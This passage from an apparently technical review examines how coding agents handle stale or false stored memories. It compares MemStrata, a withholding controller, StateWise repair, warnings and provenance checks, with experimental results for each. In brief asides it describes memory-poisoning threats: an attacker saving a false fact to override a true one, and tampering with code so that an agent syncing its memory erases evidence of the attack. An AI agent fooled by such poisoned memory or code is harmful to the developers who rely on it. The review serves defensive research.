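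Similarity distinguished restatements from all other pairs with an AUROC of 0.59. This is the chance that a random restatement scores higher than a random pair of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other pairs included unrelated facts, which are easy to recognise, so similarity is probably even worse at telling a restatement from a contradiction. At the best threshold, a third of the pairs classified as restatements were something else.

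Yadav's system, MemStrata, decides whether a new fact replaces an old one by comparing their parts instead of measuring their similarity. It splits each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as *login tokens*, *last*, *one hour*. When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different object, the system records an end date for the old one. The old fact stays in the store, but the agent no longer receives it.

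Yadav tested this on questions about renamed functions, changed settings, new library versions and restructured interfaces. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 95–100% correctly with MemStrata and 20–47% with ordinary retrieval. When the model couldn't decline to answer, it gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and almost never with MemStrata. Removing the replacement rule lowered average accuracy from 99% to 33%, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain.

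Retrieval took about 2.1 seconds with or without the rule, compared with 16–18 seconds for systems that used a language model to rank or check the results. On 50 questions about project facts that hadn't changed, accuracy was 82% with MemStrata and 86% with ordinary retrieval, a difference of two questions. An earlier version also merged facts that merely looked alike, and its accuracy on those questions was 62% because the merging discarded useful details.

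The rule caught about 97% of the updates in test sentences that followed simple templates. On messier text, the step that splits each sentence into its three parts succeeded only about 44% of the time. The study measured answers to questions, so it doesn't show how much generated code would improve.

A more basic problem is that MemStrata never checks its notes against the code. It would keep treating the stale note about `validate_token()` as valid until somebody saved a newer fact about `verify_token()`, and stale notes usually exist because nobody saved an update. The rule also favours the newest statement whether or not it is true, so an attacker who saved a false fact could invalidate the true one.

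### Leaving doubtful memories out

The harness can withhold a memory that looks doubtful from the model. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, developed a controller that makes this decision for memories of past repairs. The decision is difficult because two bugs can produce the same error message but need different fixes. For example, Python reports a missing module whether the agent has activated the wrong environment or set the wrong search path.

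The controller uses 16 measurements, including how well the best memory matches, whether another matches nearly as well, whether the commands and file paths agree, and how often similar memories were wrong before. It can then insert a memory, insert a summary of several, ask for feedback, or leave all memories out.

It learns from a system of rewards in which a wrong memory costs more than a right one earns. A verified success is worth 2 points, correctly leaving a memory out is worth 0.5, and inserting a wrong one costs 4. Suppose a memory is right with probability $p$, and ignore the smaller terms. Inserting it is then worthwhile when

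$$2p - 4(1-p) > 0.5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 0.69. This is the same kind of threshold as in the earlier rule for keeping a doubtful note, with reward points in place of minutes.

Iscan tested the controller on 32 cases that resembled a stored repair but needed a different one. Ordinary retrieval inserted a memory in all 32 cases. The controller inserted none, but a simple cut-off on the retrieval score did just as well. In another test with 56 cases, the controller made no unsafe choices, but only because it withheld the memory every time, including in 24 cases (42.9%) where the memory would have been useful.

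Iscan got a better result in a replay of 40 stored events, run with two random seeds. The share of events with a wrong memory fell from 17.5% with ordinary retrieval to zero, while the share with a verified success from memory stayed at 25%. In a similar test, 95% of the decisions took less than a third of a millisecond. But none of these tests used a language model. They scored each choice against labels attached to the case, so the results don't directly measure the code an agent would write.

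None of the 16 measurements records whether the project's code has changed. The stale note about `validate_token()` fits the invoice task well, has no competing note, and may have a good record from the months when it was true, so the controller would probably insert it.

### Repairing the memory before the agent acts

StateWise, the repair method by Peng and colleagues, waits until the agent proposes an action that would change something outside the conversation, such as a push to a shared branch. It then has the agent plan again with one memory altered or removed and everything else the same. Only memories that change the proposed action need checking at this point, however relevant the others look.

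StateWise runs a read-only check of the current value when a memory concerns a fact that software can observe, and asks the developers a question naming the disputed fact when it concerns a choice that belongs to them. It saves any correction, keeps the old version as history and has the agent plan once more. A final check blocks the new action if a necessary fact is still in doubt.

Peng and colleagues ran the same 150 cases with a correct record, with a false one, and with the record deleted.

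| Stored record | Cases handled correctly | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| False, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Deleting the false record prevented most of the unsafe actions but recovered little of the lost performance, because many tasks needed the information. StateWise did better than the ordinary agent with a correct record, so part of its advantage must come from something other than fixing the false memory, perhaps the extra checks or the developers' answers.

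Removing the step that finds out whether a record is currently true lowered the success rate the most, by 78.7 percentage points. Not saving the correction lowered it by 76.7 points, and removing the final check lowered it by only 2.7.

Correcting a false record also helped on later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation between tasks and kept only the memory store. When StateWise could repair the false record during the first task, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the record was left in place.

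StateWise needs at least one more planning call to the model for each memory it tests, and one comparison may not be enough because a model's plans can vary by chance. Some cases also require a developer's time. The experiment simulated the developers' answers, so it can't show whether real developers would answer correctly or tire of being asked. Every case had a single false record, which is simpler than a store with several that conflict.

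Someone must also supply a suitable check for each type of fact. Software can look up whether a branch is protected. For the token function, the stale note in variant B would pass a check that only confirms the function's name exists, so StateWise would need a check that reads the function or tries it with an expired token.

### Telling the agent that a memory may be wrong

A warning is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, since it adds only a few sentences to the context. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Shub Argha, who works for the agent software company Arcade.dev, reports that a warning reduced "one class of context contamination" from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled testing. The warning was that another agent had written the stored text and that it might be stale.

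This figure comes from a vendor's abstract for a conference talk, which gives no model, number of trials or method. The abstract also states that some types of attack remain unsolved. Even if the figure is accurate, the contamination still occurred a third of the time. AAIF, which is promoting the conference, calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". Argha's full design also records who wrote each memory, when, and at which commit.

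Other evidence suggests that a reminder often isn't enough. As a comparison for StateWise, Peng and colleagues prompted an agent to inspect the current project and refresh its information, but let it decide when and what to inspect. The agent inspected the project in 105 of 150 cases, but it handled only 42.0% of the 150 correctly and took an unsafe action in 15.3%. StateWise handled 88.7% correctly. Inspecting the project doesn't help much if the agent looks at the wrong thing or doesn't revise its plan afterwards.

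In two experiments described earlier, warnings at the point of use had almost no effect. Muku's agent was warned that a file might be changing, but it had no way to look up the new version. Huang, Zhang and Jia added a reminder about saved rules, which can't be true or false in the way a function name can. A warning may work better when the agent can check the claim and knows where to look, but nobody has tested that directly with a false note about code. A warning attached to every memory can't show which one is wrong, so the agent has to check them all or guess.

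### Where checking the code is not enough

Checking where a memory came from can help keep out an outsider's text, but it doesn't catch facts that have changed since an honest source recorded them. A team member wrote the note about `validate_token()`, and nobody tampered with it. In the four-task sequences, Peng and colleagues also tested MemLineage, a defence that screens memories by their origin. Agents with this defence completed 1.0% of the later tasks, the same share as agents with no defence.

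A team's decision may not be recorded in the code. In Muku's test with two login modules, the code gave no sign of which one the team had approved. An anchor could show that neither module had changed, but not which one was approved. Someone has to ask the team, and the question has to address the belief in doubt. When the agents in the StateWise experiment only asked for approval of each proposed action, they did nothing unsafe, but they completed just 23.2% of the tasks that required an action, compared with 27.2% with the false memory and no safeguard. Rejecting an action doesn't tell the agent which of its beliefs was wrong. Peng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who were repeatedly asked for confirmation began to approve requests routinely.

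The code can be wrong too, but most of these remedies treat it as the final authority, as does the sentence that Xu and Wu added to make agents follow existing code over documentation. Suppose an attacker removes the expiry check from `validate_token()`, and the memory still states that the function rejects expired tokens. The memory no longer matches the code, but it still describes what the team wants. An anchor would reveal the mismatch. If the agent then changed the memory to match the code, it would erase a useful sign of the attack.

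The EA-Graph experiment included a harmless version of this problem. The researchers had accidentally left compiled files from an older version of the reference in the projects. Two Sonnet sessions used these files as evidence and scored 0.694 and 0.718. Two others decided the files came from an unrelated version, ignored them, and scored 1.000 and 0.970. An agent likewise needs some reason to trust the code before using it to overrule a memory. The commit history can provide one by showing who removed the expiry check and whether anyone reviewed the change. If it doesn't, the agent should report the mismatch and leave the memory unchanged until a developer has looked at both the memory and the code.
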